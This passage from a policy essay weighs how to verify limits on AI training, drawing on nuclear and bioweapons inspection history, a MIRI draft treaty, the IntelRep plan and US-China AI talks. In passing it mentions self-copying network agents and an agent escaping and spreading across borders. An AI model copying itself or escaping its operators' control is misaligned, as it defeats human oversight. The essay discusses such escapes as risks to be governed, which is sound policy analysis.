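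| H100s in one place | Power for the chips alone | Can a state hide them? | Time to train a 10²⁶-operation model | Time for an equally good model five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Hardly | 12 days | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably not | 4 months | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | 3 years | 5 days |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Quite possibly | 32 years | 7 weeks |
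| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Quite possibly | 200 years | 10 months |

Today, a cluster small enough to hide is too slow to train a leading model. After five years of algorithmic progress, 100 chips in an ordinary office could do it in seven weeks. A sudden discovery could make this possible sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once.

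These figures apply only to training. Someone who runs a downloaded agent on one rented processor, as in the Palisade experiments, is already about as hard to find as someone growing a microbe at home.

### What inspectors have found

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not making any. Inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, seal containers and watch sites by camera. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

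The IAEA's board has formally found six states in breach of their agreements.

| State | Year of the finding | How the breach came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors searched the country after it lost the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported what the old one had done |
| North Korea | 1993 | Inspectors' samples contradicted its account of its plutonium |
| Libya | 2004 | Western intelligence agencies intercepted a shipment, and Libya confessed |
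| Iran | 2005 | An exiled opposition group revealed secret sites in 2002 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a secret reactor in 2007 |

Ordinary inspections supplied the first public evidence in only one of the six cases, North Korea. Iraq had run much of its secret programme close to buildings that inspectors regularly visited, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples there. Most members have since accepted these rules.

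The count understates the inspectors' effect, though, because it leaves out states that never tried to cheat for fear of getting caught. No state is known to have made a bomb from material while inspectors were watching it. Inspection forces a cheat to build a second, secret supply chain or to leave the treaty openly, as North Korea did in 2003, and either course gives other countries more warning. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. Military alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain much of the difference, but safeguards also helped countries trust that their neighbours weren't building bombs.

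Inspectors have also confirmed that a country had disarmed. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. It then opened its records and sites, and the IAEA found no sign that it had kept anything back.

Iran shows how quickly this knowledge can disappear. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors were there nearly every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that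 day, and nobody outside Iran has confirmed exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran replies that its attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Any government that expects its honest declarations to be used to choose targets has a reason to declare less, whether or not Iran's claim is true.

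### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Members meet every five years and exchange information, but the convention has no inspectors and nobody checks whether the information is true.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and joined it at the start. At about the same time it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head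 of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

This record is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years, there was one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret project with 300 staff would have about a 0.3% chance of exposure in five years. If asylum and cash rewards made defection 100 times as common, the chance would still be only about 28%. The true figure is probably much higher for an American company, because staff in an open society can talk far more easily than Soviet scientists could, but it may not be much higher for a military laboratory in a police state.

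Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets and still miss cheats. The second objection is serious because the tanks that grow vaccines can also grow anthrax, and inspectors cannot account for microbes by weight as they do for uranium, since a few cells can restart a destroyed stock. Still, inspectors allowed to interview doctors in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have exposed the Soviet lie that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak there within weeks. They would probably have been better at investigating an accident than at finding a hidden stock.

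### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The MIRI researchers have written a draft agreement that applies the nuclear approach to AI, with computing chips taking the place of uranium. The United States and China would lead it and govern it together. Its main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American state threshold. Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10²³.
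- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory onwards.
- Members must ban research that would make training much more efficient, allow it to happen outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. They must also punish people who do it.
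- If sanctions and diplomacy fail, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb equipment that someone is using to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined.

The table of chips shows the reason for the ban on research. If training kept needing less computing power, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and also think it would be wrong. But the ban would cover publishing and teaching as well as laboratory work, so in the United States it would face the same free-speech objections that courts considered in the hydrogen bomb and encryption cases.

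The draft's rules for suspicious sites would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. A member could ask for a challenge inspection, which means a visit to an undeclared site at 24 hours' notice, but every member of the executive council would have to agree, and the council would start with only those two countries. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. It should copy that rule too, because as written it relies on the two countries to spy on each other, which they would do without an agreement.

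Iran's experience is also evidence against the final rule. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent for military action, but the strikes ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was. An attack on a data centre might likewise destroy the chips that inspectors knew about and leave the world uncertain about the rest. Military action may still be better than letting someone finish a device that could kill everyone, but it should include a plan for inspectors to return.

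The draft would stop the company with the self-copying network agent, because its model takes 300 times the permitted computing. It would do much less about the small laboratory, which uses a 27-billion-parameter model that somebody else has already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and the laboratory could spend about a week adapting the model on 16 H100s without anyone's permission. The draft concentrates on training models rather than running them because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement looks weaker now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

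### One owner for all replicators

Martine Rothblatt, the critic of the Foresight guidelines, wanted the world to develop self-replicating machines in one place rather than ban them. With nanotechnology in mind, she proposed a treaty giving a new body, IntelRep, the exclusive right to produce self-replicators. Any country or company could join. IntelRep would monitor nanotechnology companies in its members' territory, and members would have to prosecute anyone who built a rival replicator.

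IntelRep would pay for itself by selling its machines' products to its members, who would resell them. Rothblatt imagines that the exclusive rights might be worth $100 billion and IntelRep could raise money by selling shares. It would run three competing laboratories. Unlike the Foresight guidelines, her plan would allow replicators to work in the open, for example to clean up after a disaster, if representatives of the people at risk agreed.

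The plan has the advantage of concentrating the danger where everyone can see it. If three laboratories each have a 1% chance of a release in a year, the chance of at least one release is about 3%, compared with 63% for 100 builders with the same individual risk. Poor countries would also have a reason to join, since they would share in the benefits.

Rothblatt wants IntelRep to make a profit so that its managers will take risks that civil servants would avoid. But too much caution seems safer than too little when nobody can recall the device once it is released. Member governments would also profit from the monopoly they enforced, so a prosecutor who charged a rival builder would be protecting the government's investment as well as the public. Separating the inspectors from the laboratories would help, as it did when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission.

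In 1946 the United States proposed a similar plan for nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto its punishments. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, opposed the plan, and it was never adopted. A country close to building such a technology has little reason to hand its work to a shared body, so a plan like Rothblatt's would have the best chance before anyone is close.

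### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any treaty on advanced AI needs the United States and China, and by late 2026 their governments were at least talking about AI. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, and that the channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

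Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This promise covers how armies use AI, so it doesn't limit what anyone may build, and outsiders would find it very hard to check. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

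Scher and colleagues lay out a six-stage plan for reaching a full treaty. The first stage includes joint declarations, the second includes secure channels between officials, and the third includes limits on training. Nothing suggests that either government is considering such limits.

The alert channel could still be useful for self-replicating devices, because an agent that escapes in one country could reach the other within hours. If the two sides used the channel promptly, both could start repairing the same flaw on the same day. But a government that reports an escape admits a failure to its rival, so it may conceal the escape instead, as the Soviet government did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The next step in the dialogue should probably be to agree on which incidents each side must report, and how soon.

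The dispute over chips makes deeper cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Such restrictions can slow foreign builders without their government's consent, but some chips still get through. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could train a 10²⁶-operation model in 12 days. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it is developing its own. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, over which the United States will have less control.

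### The danger of a state that can find everyone

Some people fear the search for hidden builders more than the builders themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if a technology ever let almost anyone cause mass destruction, civilisation could protect itself only with "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Borders replies that once such a system exists, the next ruler could easily use it to impose totalitarian rule. He points out that governments have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, and asks who will regulate the regulators.

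Mass surveillance would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 300 people in a country of 300 million are building dangerous devices. A system that catches 99% of these builders and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 297 builders and about 300,000 innocent people. Police would have to search about 1,000 homes for each builder they found.

Borders relies on the possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory that American officials helped to fund, which scientists still dispute. Sverdlovsk would have been a better example, because a Soviet state laboratory released anthrax spores there and the state then lied about it. The Soviet Union was also the largest secret maker of biological weapons on record, even though it had signed a treaty against them. However, Borders's remedy is for people to become less willing to use violence and to watch each other's moral conduct.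 That would not have stopped Robert Morris, who meant no harm.

Prosecutors could also use a broad law selectively. If Del Schlangen is right that the American ban bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories develop today, most of the industry would be breaking the law. An attorney general could then charge a company that had criticised the president and ignore its competitors, and the company would struggle to prove that the charge was political. Narrow offences and a published list of banned models would make selective prosecution harder.

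The usual reply is that controls on AI need not involve watching ordinary people. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book by two MIRI researchers, argues that a ban today could be no more intrusive than controls on nuclear weapons technology, because making a leading model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity. It adds that the treaties it calls for would bind governments too. Scher and colleagues argue that doing nothing is the greater danger to freedom, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

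The reply is convincing for large training runs, at least for now. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so inspectors could monitor the chips and leave most people alone. The burden on AI researchers would be heavier, because officials could interview them and track where they work. This could affect many people, since perhaps 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences. The webpage also acknowledges that if research continues, people might be able to do important AI work on a laptop in ten years. Monitoring chips, the mildest form of control, is therefore an option only while training is expensive, which is a strong reason for any country that intends to adopt it to do so early.

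The reply doesn't cover engineered microbes or AI agents that people have already downloaded. Finding everyone who has them really would require intrusive surveillance, so it makes more sense to control suppliers, strengthen defences and look for the microbe or agent instead of its builder. Public health officials already test sewage for viruses, which can reveal an outbreak in a city without identifying anyone. Lewis describes a Foresight Institute project that explored open-source sensors for detecting threats while protecting privacy.

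### Limits on the state's own powers

A legislature can give officials strong powers over builders and still limit how they use them. The table shows where four safeguards appear in the laws and proposals from this debate.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants or protection for homes | The British superintelligence bill keeps its inspectors out of private homes | A duty to get a warrant for surprise visits to businesses would add protection |
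| Judicial review | The AI Kill Switch Act allows an appeal to a court; the EU's highest court can cancel fines under the AI Act | The express right under the British shutdown amendment applies only if the government suspected an offence |
| Expiry dates | Orders to stop work under the British superintelligence bill last up to six months | Ministers can renew them; orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date |
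| The same rules for state laboratories | The MIRI draft binds governments; US select agent rules cover army laboratories | The EU Act exempts AI made only for defence or national security; the Kill Switch Act covers only large companies |

Requiring warrants need not prevent routine inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but that they can get one without suspecting a crime, by showing that a neutral plan selected the site. An AI inspector could choose laboratories at random and apply to a judge for warrants, which would also make it harder for a minister to single out a disliked company.

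Courts protect people less well when they hear only one side. From 1979 to 2012, the secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected 11 of about 34,000 government applications. Its defenders point out that officials often revise weak applications before the judges decide. Even so, a court that hears secret evidence about an AI company should also hear a lawyer with security clearance argue the other side.

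An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic. In 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Officials who want to renew an order against a builder should have to produce new evidence, and an independent judge should decide whether it justifies renewal.

Governments will resist the rule on state laboratories most strongly, because it exposes their own secrets. Even the MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence data centres than to commercial ones, although a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so at the military and intelligence sites. Each country could partly make up for this by sending in its own security-cleared inspectors who do not report to the defence ministry, but foreign governments would still have to decide whether to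 believe them.
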